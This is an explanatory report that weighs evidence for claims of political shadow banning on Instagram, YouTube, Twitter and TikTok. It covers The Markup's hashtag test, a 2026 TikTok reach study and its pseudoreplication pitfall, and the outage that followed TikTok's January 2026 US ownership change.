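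#### Comments under the same post

That study examined comments. Meta announced in March 2025 that an AI system would personalise the order of comments on Instagram, using predictions such as how likely a person is to reply to a comment, report it or scroll past. Two people could then see the same post about a Senate vote and form different impressions of what everyone else thought.

Nutakki and colleagues collected the comments that were visible without scrolling on 200 posts, half from news outlets ranging from MSNBC to Breitbart and half from accounts about subjects such as sport, food and pets. Each test account viewed every post twice, through connections in New York and Texas. For each pair of viewings, the researchers calculated

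$$\text{variation} = \frac{\text{comments that appear in only one viewing}}{\text{total comments across both viewings}}$$

On average, 12% of comments differed, or roughly one of the ten in each viewing. Variation was lower on news posts (6%) than on others (17%) after adjusting for factors such as the number of comments. The account's party made a difference of a few percentage points at most.

The order of the comments varied much more. Among comments that appeared in both viewings, an average of about 50% changed position on news posts and about 70% on other posts. This could matter because people read the first comment more often than the tenth, but the researchers describe their analysis of comment order as preliminary.

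The study is exploratory, and its small party effect is not good evidence that Instagram treats the two sides alike. The accounts were about a day old, so Instagram had little data for personalizing what they saw. Most commenters also shared the outlet's politics, so replacing one comment under a Breitbart post with another would seldom change the political slant of the comments shown. No account viewed the posts twice from the same place, so some of the 12% could be random variation between viewings. A stronger test would use accounts with months of history and posts that draw comments from supporters of both parties.

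Researchers at the Paris School of Economics, Bocconi University and the University of St. Gallen have registered a longer experiment, *Curating your Feed*, with Instagram users aged 18 to 35. They will teach some of the users to curate their feeds and measure the effect on the content they see and on their political attitudes. The trial is due to run until the end of 2027.

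## Claims that one side is being hidden, and how they have been tested

Most accusations of political suppression start with a post that disappeared, a search that returned nothing or a view count that fell. Companies have admitted some of the underlying faults, usually calling them errors, but this doesn't show that the faults hit one side harder or that anyone intended them to. Testing whether one side was hit harder requires comparing the two. The most careful comparison on TikTok found no significant gap in reach, though it could have missed a fairly large one.

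### Conservative complaints

Republican complaints about shadow bans became prominent in 2018, when Twitter's search box briefly stopped suggesting the usernames of several Republicans, including Representatives Jim Jordan and Matt Gaetz. Twitter attributed this to a bug that had affected hundreds of thousands of users across the political spectrum. Gabriel Nicholas, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, argues in *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* that many conservatives already believed Twitter was hiding their posts. In May 2021 Florida's governor signed a law that banned platforms from reducing the visibility of posts by or about state and local candidates without telling the user. A judge blocked it before it took effect.

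In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into the issue that covered bans, shadow bans and demonetisation (Fortune, *FTC chair announces inquiry into ‘Big Tech censorship’*, 2025). Stepman (2025), in *FTC Comments Accuse Big Tech of Widespread Censorship*, found that many public comments were complaints about the treatment of conservative content and about opaque algorithms. The FTC had asked for people's experiences of censorship, so the comments can't show how often it happens or whether liberals experience it less.

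By August 2026 the FTC was in the final stages of preparing a possible lawsuit against YouTube, according to anonymous sources in Insurance Journal's *FTC Probing YouTube Over Social Media Policies* (2026). Investigators were examining whether YouTube broke its own policies when it banned or demoted content, and whether those policies misled people about what they could post. In a case on those grounds, the FTC would not need to show that YouTube treated conservatives worse than anyone else.

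Nobody disputes that YouTube banned channels under its old rules on elections and COVID-19, but accounts differ on why it had those rules. In a September 2025 letter to Congress, Alphabet blamed pressure from the Biden administration, but several YouTube executives contradicted this in testimony, according to Android Authority's *YouTube execs flat-out deny claims Biden admin pushed for censorship* (2025). Alphabet also promised in the letter to protect free expression whatever the political atmosphere, as CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation* reports. YouTube made the bans openly, so they are not evidence that it secretly demoted the conservative channels it left up.

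A 2021 report from New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called the claim of anti-conservative bias "a falsehood with no reliable evidence to support it", as quoted in Rekdal's *What Is a Shadowban and Why Does It Matter?* That conclusion is too strong for these three platforms, because the lack of reliable evidence is partly due to a lack of data. Kazaryan, in a submission to the FTC, cites a 2020 Media Matters study in which right-leaning pages received more interactions than left-leaning or non-aligned ones. This shows that conservatives could reach large audiences, but a popular page might have been even more popular without a demotion.

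The audits are more informative. During the 2024 campaign, TikTok's feed leaned Republican for new accounts, which is hard to reconcile with a general policy of hiding conservatives on TikTok. The YouTube audits had opposite results, and nobody has published a comparable count for Instagram in the United States. These results don't rule out a shadow ban on a particular conservative creator.

### Pro-Palestinian posts on Instagram

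Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) contains the largest collection of complaints about Instagram. After the Hamas-led attack on Israel on October 7, 2023 and the start of the war in Gaza, the organisation asked the public, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, for examples of online censorship of any view on Israel and Palestine. Its researchers reviewed 1,285 emailed reports and kept 1,050 cases from Instagram and Facebook. The content supported Palestine in 1,049 of these cases and Israel in one.

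That ratio is weak evidence of how the platforms treat the two sides. Human Rights Watch cautions that it "does not necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship". People who follow a human rights group may be more likely to support Palestine. The researchers also excluded cases when they could not confirm that the content was peaceful support for Palestine or Palestinians, a test written with one side's posts in mind. The ratio also depends on how much each side posts. If Instagram wrongly removed one post in a thousand from each side, and one side posted ten times as much, that side would have ten times as many genuine complaints.

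The individual cases are stronger evidence than the ratio. Many users had a removal notice, so Instagram had clearly acted. Hundreds of cases involved neutral mentions of Hamas, and in more than 300 the user could not appeal because the option was missing or did not work. Shadow bans were harder to prove. Several hundred users reported one. Some supplied screenshots of their view counts before and after they began posting about Palestine, or showed that their accounts no longer appeared in search, while others relied on what Human Rights Watch calls a "hunch".

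Meta acknowledged several faults. It said it had fixed a bug on October 18, 2023 that reduced the reach of Stories resharing Reels and posts, and that the bug had affected users worldwide, whatever they posted about. It also apologised after Instagram's automatic translation inserted the word "terrorist" into some Palestinian users' profiles.

Meta made one change deliberately, announcing on October 13 that it had temporarily lowered its threshold for acting against potentially violating and borderline content so that it would recommend less of it. The Markup's *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta normally hid content when its systems rated it at least 80% likely to be hostile speech, and cut this to 40% for parts of the Middle East. A comment rated 50% likely to be hostile would have stayed visible under the old threshold but not the new one.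 If the ratings were accurate, half of such comments would not have been hostile.

Meta's written rules can also affect one side more than the other without naming either. Its policy on dangerous organisations draws heavily on US terrorist lists, which include Hamas. Because Hamas governed Gaza, Palestinians were more likely to break the policy by discussing their own government. The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility made this point in a 2022 review, and concluded that Meta's actions in May 2021 appeared to have harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression. The review is better evidence of unequal treatment than the 1,049 cases because it identifies a cause and Meta paid for it.

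#### The Markup's test

The Markup tried to reproduce users' complaints with 82 new Instagram accounts and 14 existing ones. *How We Investigated Shadowbanning on Instagram* (2024) describes groups of ten accounts, including a control group that did nothing Instagram could interpret as breaking its rules. The reporters invented a hashtag, #markuptest, so that only their accounts would use it, and checked which posts appeared on its page.

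The Markup assigned 20 accounts to post photos of tanks, soldiers and destroyed buildings from the war, none showing casualties. After a week, only 6 of 19 war photos had ever appeared under the hashtag, compared with more than 95% of the other posts. In a second round, fewer than a third of the war photos ever appeared, compared with 92% of the rest. The Markup concluded that Instagram was 8.5 times as likely to hide a war photo as any other post. That ratio would fit about 68% of war photos and 8% of other posts staying hidden. Instagram did not notify the accounts, and Meta declined to explain the difference.

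The gap is too large to dismiss as chance, but it concerns war imagery rather than support for Palestine. The sample photos The Markup published came from the Israeli military. A filter that hides pictures of tanks would restrict posts by Israeli soldiers and Gazan journalists alike, though it would hurt whichever side relied on them more. The test also covered a hashtag page, so it can't show whether Instagram kept the photos out of Explore or Reels.

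Instagram was inconsistent even with harmless posts. Some accounts found no results for #markuptest while others saw the page normally. The reporters created another hashtag for uncontroversial pictures and flagged 11 of the posts as spam. Almost two weeks later, Instagram hid that hashtag's page for several hours. The delay makes it uncertain whether the spam reports caused this. If they did, opponents of a cause could get its hashtag hidden without any bias at Meta.

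The Markup found a few complaints from supporters of Israel but no wider evidence of suppression on that side. Meta acknowledged making mistakes but denied deliberately suppressing any particular voice. A review it commissioned found unequal effects, which are compatible with that denial. Shao's evidence from likes on pro-Palestinian and Zionist accounts indirectly supports the complaints.

### Black and LGBTQ creators

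During the George Floyd protests of 2020, Black Lives Matter activists accused TikTok of showing their videos much less often on the For You feed. TikTok attributed the problem to a technical glitch. It also apologised to the Black community, according to The Conversation's *What is shadowbanning?*

Rekdal quotes a TikTok user who told Time that their videos had been getting thousands of views each before they posted protest footage, and barely 1,000 afterwards. TikTok might have demoted the videos, or many of the creator's usual viewers might have skipped the protest footage, leading the recommender to show the next upload to fewer people, and the creator could not tell which from the view counts.

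In 2021, users reported that TikTok flagged content as inappropriate if the creator's profile contained the word "Black", and in February 2022 people found that it was restricting LGBTQ-related keywords. A word filter is easier to test than a fall in views, because a user can change one word and try again.

The clearest proof that TikTok secretly restricted recommendations comes from internal documents that The Intercept published in 2020. In them, TikTok told moderators to keep videos out of the For You feed if they showed people with "ugly facial looks" or "too many wrinkles", or had slums in the background. TikTok said the rules were an attempt to prevent bullying and were no longer in use. But the documents didn't mention bullying, and the stated reason for the rules was to retain new users. The documents are a good reason not to accept a general denial of shadow banning without further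 evidence.

Instagram restricted searches for some LGBTQ terms as sensitive or sexually suggestive. In January 2025 a Meta spokesperson said this was a mistake, according to Latin Times' *Democrat Instagram Hashtag Blocked* (2025).

### The missing Democratic hashtags

The day after Trump's inauguration, Instagram users found that searches for #Democrat and #Democrats returned nothing. The hashtag #Republican returned 3.3 million posts, according to a BBC report that MTV Lebanon reprinted as *Instagram hides search results for Democrats*. Anyone who typed "Democrats" saw a notice that the results might contain sensitive content. Leiden University's *Instagram ‘accidentally’ blocks democrat-related search terms* (2025) adds that hashtags naming Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Barack Obama also returned nothing.

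Meta told the BBC that the error affected hashtags "across the political spectrum". Some reporting supports this. The BBC found limited results for "Republicans", and Kowatek's *Instagram blocked searches for #democrats and other political hashtags* lists #republicans and #jan6th among the blocked terms. Latin Times got suggestions for "democrat" and "republicans" but none for "democrats" and "republican". Its results for the Republican terms differ from the BBC's, perhaps because the reporters searched at different times or one typed a word and the other clicked a hashtag.

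The block certainly happened, since Meta admitted it and several outlets saw it. It affected terms on both sides, though the published examples include more Democratic ones. Many users suspected a political motive because Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had attended the inauguration, but nobody has produced evidence of one, and Meta did not explain the cause. Searching for matched lists of Democratic and Republican terms from the same accounts at the same hour would have shown how unevenly the block affected the two sides.

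### How people conclude that they are shadow banned

CDT asked American social media users about shadow bans in its *Social Media Shadowbanning Survey* (2022), a questionnaire finalised in November 2021. About 9.2% believed that a platform had shadow banned them in the past year, according to MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned*. The figure was 8.1% for Facebook, 4.1% for Twitter, 3.8% for Instagram and 3.2% for TikTok. In the sample itself, 274 of 1,205 people (23%) held this belief, so CDT presumably recruited extra believers and weighted the results to represent all users.

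Thakur reports in *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"* that people who believed they had been shadowbanned were disproportionately male, Republican, Hispanic or non-cisgender. Asked why they thought it had happened, 39% named their political views and 29% their positions on social issues. The higher rate among Republicans could mean that platforms demoted them more often, or that they had heard more about shadow bans and were quicker to suspect one when a post did badly.

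The most common sign was a drop in likes, comments or other engagement, which 44% of believers cited. Another 42% had checked whether their posts were visible from a second account. Checking from a second account is better for finding a hidden comment or a profile missing from search, but it doesn't work well for a personalised feed, because two accounts with different histories should see different videos.

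Some users pool their evidence. The University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* (2024) describes members of marginalised groups testing one another's suspicions and sharing the results, which the researchers call "collaborative algorithm investigation". This can quickly expose a word filter or a broken search. It has the same weakness as a single creator's comparison when used to measure reach, because nobody knows how many views the posts would have received otherwise.

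Researchers studying Twitter could sometimes check users' beliefs about shadow banning against visible restrictions. Nicholas cites a French study of more than 2.5 million profiles that found nearly one in 40 hidden from search, search suggestions or replies. About one in 25 American users believed Twitter had shadow banned them. The rates are similar, but the users who believed this were not necessarily the ones restricted. Another study repeatedly tested roughly 25,000 US accounts and found that shadow bans were rare and mostly affected accounts that behaved like bots. Outsiders can't see demotion in TikTok's For You feed in the same way, so researchers have to infer it from views.

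### A test of reach on TikTok

In July 2026, Ibrahim and Girmay, at New York University Abu Dhabi, released a test of such an inference. Between April 3 and 28, they tracked 67 public TikTok accounts on opposite sides of three subjects: US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, and Israel and Palestine. Every hour, their software recorded the views, likes, comments, shares and saves on each account's recent videos, producing 556,946 readings of 2,753 videos.

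The researchers found the accounts by searching Google for prominent voices on each side, and chose accounts with a similar range of audience sizes for both. The accounts had between about 2,500 and 22 million followers and included campaigns, news outlets, militaries and independent creators. The researchers used votes from three language models to decide whether each video was about one of the subjects. They took a video's side from the account that posted it, which reduced errors from models misreading sarcasm or Arabic. In a check of clearly partisan videos, the models' labels matched the account's side 93.1% of the time.

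Their measure of reach was

$$\text{views per 1,000 followers} = 1000 \times \frac{\text{views}}{\text{followers}}$$

The researchers took the highest reading for each video, then the median of those readings across each account's videos on the subject, to get one number per account. They fixed the main analysis in advance so that they could not later choose the version with the most striking result.

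To compare the sides they used Cliff's delta, which depends only on which account in each pair did better:

$$\delta = \frac{\text{pairs that side A wins} - \text{pairs that side B wins}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Delta runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that each side has the higher value equally often. Pairing each of the 17 pro-Trump accounts with each of the 14 anti-Trump accounts gives 238 pairs. The delta for reach was 0.08, so the pro-Trump account had the higher reach in about 129 pairs and the anti-Trump account in about 109. In the results below, positive numbers mean an advantage for pro-Trump, pro-Israel or pro-enforcement accounts.

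| | Trump | Israel and Palestine | Immigration enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts for and against (or pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian) | 17 and 14 | 13 and 12 | 6 and 5 |
| Videos on the subject | 143 and 246 | 101 and 305 | 8 and 13 |
| Delta for reach | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.34 to 0.49 | −0.41 to 0.51 | −0.67 to 0.73 |
| p-value for reach | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
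| Delta for engagement per view | −0.51 | −0.64 | −0.13 |

None of the differences in reach is statistically significant. Immigration enforcement had too few accounts and videos to support any conclusion.

#### How the same data gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰

Ibrahim and Girmay then ran the comparison counting each video as one independent observation, and finally counting each hourly reading as one.

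| Unit of analysis | Trump | Israel and Palestine |
|---|---|---|
| Account | δ = 0.08, p = 0.71 | δ = 0.06, p = 0.81 |
| Video | δ = 0.40, p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | δ = 0.24, p = 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Hourly reading | p too small for the software to represent | p = 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷ |

Pooling repeated readings of the same videos made it look almost certain that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos had lower reach. That certainty was unjustified because readings of the same video are nearly identical. A video with 50,000 views at noon may have 50,100 at one o'clock, and the second number adds almost no information about how TikTok treats the side the video supports. Counting such readings as separate evidence is a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication.

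The design effect measures how much repetition inflates a sample. For groups of similar size, the standard formula is

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the average number of readings per video, and *ρ* is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that lies between videos instead of between readings of one video. The 940 videos on the three subjects had 173,050 readings, or about 184 each, and *ρ* was 0.98. The design effect is therefore

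$$1 + (184 - 1) \times 0.98 \approx 180$$

Dividing 173,050 by 180 gives about 960, so the readings provide roughly as much information as 960 independent videos. Even 960 is too high for comparing political sides, because the videos came from only a few dozen accounts, and videos from the same account tend to do similarly well.

A test statistic grows with the square root of the sample size, so treating each video as 180 independent observations multiplies the statistic by about 13. An unremarkable difference of one standard error, with a p-value of about 0.32, would become a difference of 13 standard errors, with a p-value of around 10⁻⁴⁰.

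The researchers also randomly assigned political sides to the accounts 3,000 times, which removed any real connection between side and reach. A sound test should still give a significant result in about 5% of such trials. The account-level test did so in 4%, and the pooled test in 95%. A p-value from the pooled test therefore can't be used as evidence of a shadow ban.

Pseudoreplication doesn't explain why the size of the gap for Trump rises from 0.08 to 0.40 when videos are compared instead of accounts. One reason could be that comparing videos gives more weight to accounts that post a lot, since the number of relevant videos per account ranged from 1 to 164. A few prolific anti-Trump accounts with low reach per follower could produce most of the gap. The gap would then support a claim about those accounts, but would be weak evidence about anti-Trump accounts in general.

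#### Account size, video age and language

The pro-Palestinian accounts were also larger, with a median of 274,000 followers, 3.6 times the pro-Israel median. This lowers their views per follower, because views on TikTok don't rise in proportion to followers. Among the Trump accounts, the relationship implies that an account with ten times the followers would get about 5.4 times the views, and so 46% fewer views per follower. Among the accounts on Israel and Palestine, follower count made almost no difference to views, so dividing by it lowered the pro-Palestinian figure even more.

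Age was another problem, because older videos have had longer to collect views. The software first recorded the typical pro-Israel video 128 hours after its creation, and the typical pro-Palestinian video within an hour. Most pro-Palestinian videos were also in Arabic, while almost none of the pro-Israel ones were. Among English-language videos alone, the delta for reach was −0.21, which slightly favours the pro-Palestinian side but is not significant.

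Ibrahim and Girmay fitted another model to individual videos, adjusting for followers and age and allowing for similarity between videos from the same account. Pro-Trump videos had about 2.3 times the views of comparable anti-Trump videos, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 6 times. The p-value was 0.07, or 0.22 with a method better suited to so few accounts. The estimate is far too uncertain to establish that anti-Trump videos were suppressed, but suppression would produce a difference in this direction, and a twofold gap would matter a good deal to a creator. When the researchers used only videos they first recorded within 24 hours of posting, the account-level difference was in the opposite direction, which makes the effect weak evidence for either side.

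#### More engagement without more reach

Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian accounts got significantly more reactions per view. The gap was large for likes, shares and saves, and close to zero for comments. It held among English-language videos about Israel and Palestine. It remained significant under the correction for multiple tests that the researchers chose in advance, but was borderline under the strictest correction.

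Ibrahim and Girmay interpret this as a sign of a more engaged audience rather than of suppression. That is reasonable, but there are two other possibilities. If TikTok's recommender rewards likes and shares, videos with more of them per view might be expected to reach more people. Equal reach would then be consistent with equal treatment but lower than engagement predicts. A demotion could also raise engagement per view by removing strangers from the audience, since followers react more often. Data on views from followers and from the For You feed could separate these explanations, but only the creators and TikTok have it.

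#### What the test could have missed

The confidence intervals exclude a delta above about 0.5 in favour of the pro-Trump or pro-Israel side, but 0.5 is a large effect, meaning that an account from the favoured side would have the higher reach in three-quarters of all pairs. The test had only a 63% to 70% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it is much better evidence against blanket suppression than against a moderate disadvantage.

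Because the test uses the median, it can also miss demotions of single videos. The typical account had five relevant videos, and its median would not have changed if TikTok had hidden the two that would have done worst anyway. A creator who complains that TikTok demoted one clip about Gaza could therefore be right without the demotion affecting the result.

View counts depend on both what the recommender did and what audiences wanted, and these counts were worldwide rather than American. The accounts were not a random sample of political TikTok. The test also covered only TikTok, so it can't be used to assess the complaints about Instagram, where many users had received removal notices.

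The finding also doesn't contradict the 2024 audit Ibrahim worked on. That study recorded which party's videos TikTok recommended to new accounts during a campaign, while this one measured how many views existing creators received 17 months after the election. A feed can show one party more often because that party posts more, even if the typical creator on each side gets the same number of views.

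### Earlier studies of Israel and Palestine videos

Ibrahim and Girmay contrast their method with earlier comparisons that had no independent unit of analysis or used individual videos as the unit. One widely cited report compared hashtag totals on TikTok and Instagram. Yarchi and Boxman-Shabtai (2025) used hashtags to find and compare 318 TikTok videos from the May 2021 fighting between Israel and Hamas. They treated each video as independent, although one creator could have posted several. The average follower count also differed about tenfold between the two sides.

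Their design was less flawed than pooling hourly readings, so the p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰ does not illustrate it fairly. The comparison of individual videos in the 2026 data is closer to their design. It gave a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁴ for Israel and Palestine, which most researchers would accept as a clear finding, but the p-value rose to 0.81 when the analysis treated each account, rather than each video, as the unit.

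Radway and Edelson (2025), of Cybersecurity for Democracy, published total and typical view counts for videos about Israel and Gaza on TikTok. The average pro-Palestinian video had almost five times as many views as the average pro-Israel one, but the median pro-Palestinian video had fewer views than the median pro-Israel one. A few viral videos can produce this pattern. If four videos get 800 views each and a fifth gets 21,800, their average is 5,000 and their median is 800. If five videos get 1,000 views each, their average and median are both 1,000. Someone could use the averages to argue that TikTok amplified pro-Palestinian videos, or the medians to argue that it suppressed them.

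The result on engagement has held up better. Yarchi and Boxman-Shabtai also found that pro-Palestinian videos drew more engagement in 2021. The 2026 study found the same among different accounts, using the account as the unit of analysis.

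## TikTok after the January 2026 change of US ownership

On January 22, 2026, a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, took charge of TikTok in the United States. Within days, users and several prominent Democrats accused it of hiding criticism of President Trump. The best analysis of that week suggests that a data-centre outage caused most of what they noticed. The analysis could not establish whether the new owners had changed the recommender, and nobody seems to have published an audit comparing Americans' feeds before and after the deal.

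### Who owns TikTok and who controls the recommender

In April 2024, Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's US business or face a ban. A deal would satisfy the law only if the president determined that a foreign adversary no longer controlled the app and that the US business had no "operational relationship" with ByteDance. The law rules out "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm", according to *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The deadline was January 19, 2025, but Trump postponed enforcement five times before the deal closed.

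The joint venture's founding statement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, lists the owners. Three managing investors hold 15% each: the US cloud-computing company Oracle, the US private equity firm Silver Lake, and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just below the 20% at which the law would treat the venture as foreign-controlled. Eight other investors, including Michael Dell's family office and an affiliate of the trading firm Susquehanna, share the remaining 35.1%.

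Axios' *Scoop* (2025), citing an internal memo, reported that affiliates of existing ByteDance investors would hold nearly a third of the venture. Together with ByteDance, they would hold about half.

Adam Presser, formerly TikTok's head of operations and trust and safety, runs the venture, according to Michigan Public (2026). The board has seven members, most of them American. It includes executives from Oracle, Silver Lake, MGX and Susquehanna, as well as Shou Chew, chief executive of TikTok's global business.

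The venture's statement and a letter from a US senator, Markey (2026), show how the companies divide the work.

| Part of TikTok in the United States | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| The recommender's original code | ByteDance, which licenses it to the joint venture |
| Retraining, testing and updating the recommender | The joint venture, using data from US users |
| Hosting the recommender and US user data | Oracle's US cloud |
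| Reviewing source code | The joint venture, with Oracle's help |
| Content rules and moderation | The joint venture |
| Shopping, advertising, marketing and links to TikTok abroad | US companies belonging to TikTok's global business |

The joint venture therefore has the final say on eligibility rules, and it initially kept TikTok's written guidelines. Its control of the ranking is harder to assess because ByteDance supplied the technology and the licence is not public.

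Retraining a recommender means having it learn again from a chosen set of data. In the scoring formula described earlier, this would change the predicted probabilities, such as the chance that a person finishes a video, but not necessarily the weights on those predictions, which a company can set separately. Suppose the old model had learned partly from viewers abroad, who tend to skip clips about the US Senate. A model trained only on Americans might predict more interest in those clips and rank them higher, even if nobody at the company wanted more politics. A change in political content after retraining would therefore be weak evidence that the owners had interfered.

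### Fears about Beijing and about Trump's allies

The older fear is that the Chinese government could use ByteDance to collect Americans' data or influence what they see. Chinese law can require ByteDance to help with intelligence work. The Supreme Court emphasised data collection when it upheld the 2024 law, but the appeals court had also considered propaganda and censorship. *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition* (Tan, Reid and Doe, 2026) quotes the appeals court as writing that TikTok "would try to comply" if China asked it to manipulate content in the United States. That statement does not establish that TikTok had already manipulated content at China's request.

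Critics of the deal argue that it still leaves China a way to access TikTok. According to FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington research institute, earlier efforts to check TikTok's software for security flaws stalled because there was so much code. Project Texas, an earlier arrangement with Oracle, was supposed to separate ByteDance from American users' data, but ByteDance employees allegedly still had access to some of it. Gordon (2026), in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, observes that the new structure looks much like a plan ByteDance proposed years earlier.

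Markey describes the problems with relying on code review. TikTok's algorithms contain an estimated two billion lines of code, and a Justice Department official said in 2024 that Oracle expected a review to take three years. Even a complete review might not reveal whether a small change that lowers the rank of some videos was made for commercial or political reasons. Markey also imagines ByteDance including a harmful change in an urgent security update. The venture would then have to choose between checking the update thoroughly and protecting its users quickly.

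The newer fear is that the venture will favour Trump. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, is a close ally of the president, and the Ellison family has reshaped the broadcaster CBS to appeal to conservatives, according to NHPR's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the reporter that the law had in effect let the president choose TikTok's owners. Trump welcomed them as "Great American Patriots" and wrote that TikTok would be "an important Voice". Techdirt's *TikTok Deal Done And It's Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025) argued that the deal had significantly worsened the problems for which TikTok was most criticised.

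Tan, Reid and Doe make both accusations in a case against Trump and the acting attorney general. Tan and Reid own shares in Alphabet and Meta, TikTok's competitors, and Doe is a former ByteDance employee using a pseudonym. They allege that ByteDance staff still obtain aggregated data about American users, and that the two businesses share software, AI models and personnel. They also allege that investors in the venture, or those investors' leaders, gave millions to Trump's political projects or put billions into his businesses. They have a financial interest in the outcome. The government planned to ask the court to dismiss the case, and the court does not appear to have ruled.

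In both cases, critics have identified people with the means and a possible motive to influence the feed, but that isn't evidence that they have done it. Both groups also have commercial reasons not to. ByteDance could lose its remaining US business if someone proved Chinese manipulation. An obvious tilt towards Trump could drive away Democrats, who are more likely than Republicans to use TikTok.

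The two fears also need to be tested with different videos. Chinese interference might affect videos about Taiwan, Hong Kong or the Uyghurs, while interference on Trump's behalf might affect videos about the president or immigration enforcement. The accusations in January concerned the second group of videos.

### The outage and the accusations

A winter storm caused power cuts across the mid-Atlantic and the South from January 24 to 26. Reports of a TikTok outage began at about 4 a.m. Eastern time on January 25, three days after the deal.

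Users complained that videos criticising Trump or Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency carrying out immigration raids, would not upload or got no views. Many of these videos were about the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti, a protester in Minneapolis. Other users reported seeing much less politics in their For You feeds. Senator Chris Murphy and the singer Billie Eilish were among those who raised concerns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom spearheads investigation into TikTok for alleged suppression of anti-Trump content*.

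We Got This Covered reports that TikTok blamed a "major infrastructure issue triggered by a power outage" at a US data centre and denied deliberate censorship. An outage can leave a video's view count at zero because TikTok fails to show the video to anyone or because it shows the video but fails to update the counter. To the creator, both look the same as a shadow ban. A person who posted only about Pretti that weekend also had no way of knowing that cooking videos had stalled too.

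#### "Epstein" in private messages

Some users found they could not send private messages containing "Epstein", a reference to Jeffrey Epstein, the late sex offender whose past friendship with Trump was a political issue. California governor Gavin Newsom's office tried to send one and received a warning that it might violate TikTok's guidelines, according to Engadget's *California will investigate TikTok's alleged censorship of anti-Trump posts*. TikTok said it had no rule against sharing the name in messages and was investigating why some users had problems.

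The power cut is a less obvious explanation for this fault, because a warning about guidelines suggests that a safety filter acted on the message. The filter may have blocked messages whenever it could not reach a server, but then it should also have blocked messages without the name. A simple test would have been to send the same message with "Epstein", then with another well-known surname, then with an invented one.

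The fault also concerned private messages, whereas most people were arguing about the For You feed. A message filter does not affect what appears in that feed. It could show that the company was restricting a politically awkward subject, but not that the recommender was demoting videos about it.

#### Newsom's review

On January 26, Newsom announced a review of TikTok's conduct and called on the California Department of Justice to determine whether the company had broken state law. The Star's *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing Trump criticism* (2026) reports that Newsom's office said it had "independently confirmed instances" of TikTok suppressing content critical of Trump but did not elaborate. The only test the office is known to have described is the blocked message, which is weak evidence that TikTok suppressed criticism of the president.

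Techdirt's *Hey Gavin Newsom! Investigating TikTok’s Moderation Is Just As Unconstitutional* compared Newsom's review to the Texas and Florida moderation laws that reached the Supreme Court in *Moody v. NetChoice*. The comparison is imperfect because those states had passed new laws restricting moderation, while Newsom asked whether TikTok had broken existing ones. But any penalty for favouring one political side would probably face the same First Amendment objection.

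Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, listed the review as "under deliberation" at the end of January. Neither Newsom nor California's Department of Justice appears to have announced a result by early December.

### The keyword analysis

In *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (Good Authority, 2026), Benjamin Guinaudeau of Université Laval and seven other academics used public data to examine the claims. They analyzed more than 100,000 videos, according to NHPR.

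The researchers counted public videos from January 1 to 29 that had certain keywords in their descriptions or metadata. Three of the keywords related to immigration enforcement: "ice", "alex pretti" and "renee good", a woman whom an ICE agent had killed earlier that month. Two others, "trump" and "epstein", were also political. For comparison, they used "recipe" and "oscar" (the film awards).

Researchers found no large drop in political videos on January 22, when ownership changed. On January 25, the number of videos for each keyword fell almost to zero. The numbers for the three immigration-related keywords recovered about 24 hours later. Total views fell sharply after the outage and then began to recover, in a similar pattern for political and non-political videos.

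#### Why recipes matter

The recipe and Oscar videos serve as a control group, which the users' own reports lacked. One way to express the comparison is

$$\text{relative change} = \frac{\text{political videos after} \div \text{political videos before}}{\text{other videos after} \div \text{other videos before}}$$

If political videos fell from 10,000 a day to 200 and recipe videos fell from 20,000 to 400, both would be at 2% of their earlier level. The relative change (the ratio of those two percentages) would be 1, meaning that political videos fell no more sharply than recipe videos. If recipe videos had stayed at 20,000, the relative change would be 0.02, which would be strong evidence that TikTok was blocking political videos. Guinaudeau and colleagues compared trends on charts instead of calculating this ratio, but a fall almost to zero in every category is clear enough without it.

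The timing also suggests an outage rather than a new rule against political videos. Such a rule could have started at any time after the deal, but it would not normally stop people from posting recipes or end a day later. The storm could plausibly have caused a failure at that hour. Oracle has three data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, within the area the storm hit, though their location alone does not prove that one of them failed.

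A company could in theory have used the outage as cover for a smaller change to political content. Such a change would show up as a weaker recovery for political content than for recipes after January 26. The researchers saw no sign of a lasting gap between the two, but their data end on January 29.

#### What the analysis could not test

The keywords do not separate criticism from support. A video praising an ICE raid and a video condemning it both count as "ice" videos. Suppose critical videos received 80% of the views in this category. If TikTok had hidden all of them, total views would have fallen by 80%, an obvious drop. If it had hidden one in 20 of them, with typical view counts, the total would have fallen by 4%, which is hard to distinguish from changes caused by daily news. Guinaudeau and colleagues accept that TikTok might have suppressed a small number of posts, or suppressed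 a larger number and offset the lost views by promoting posts from the other side.

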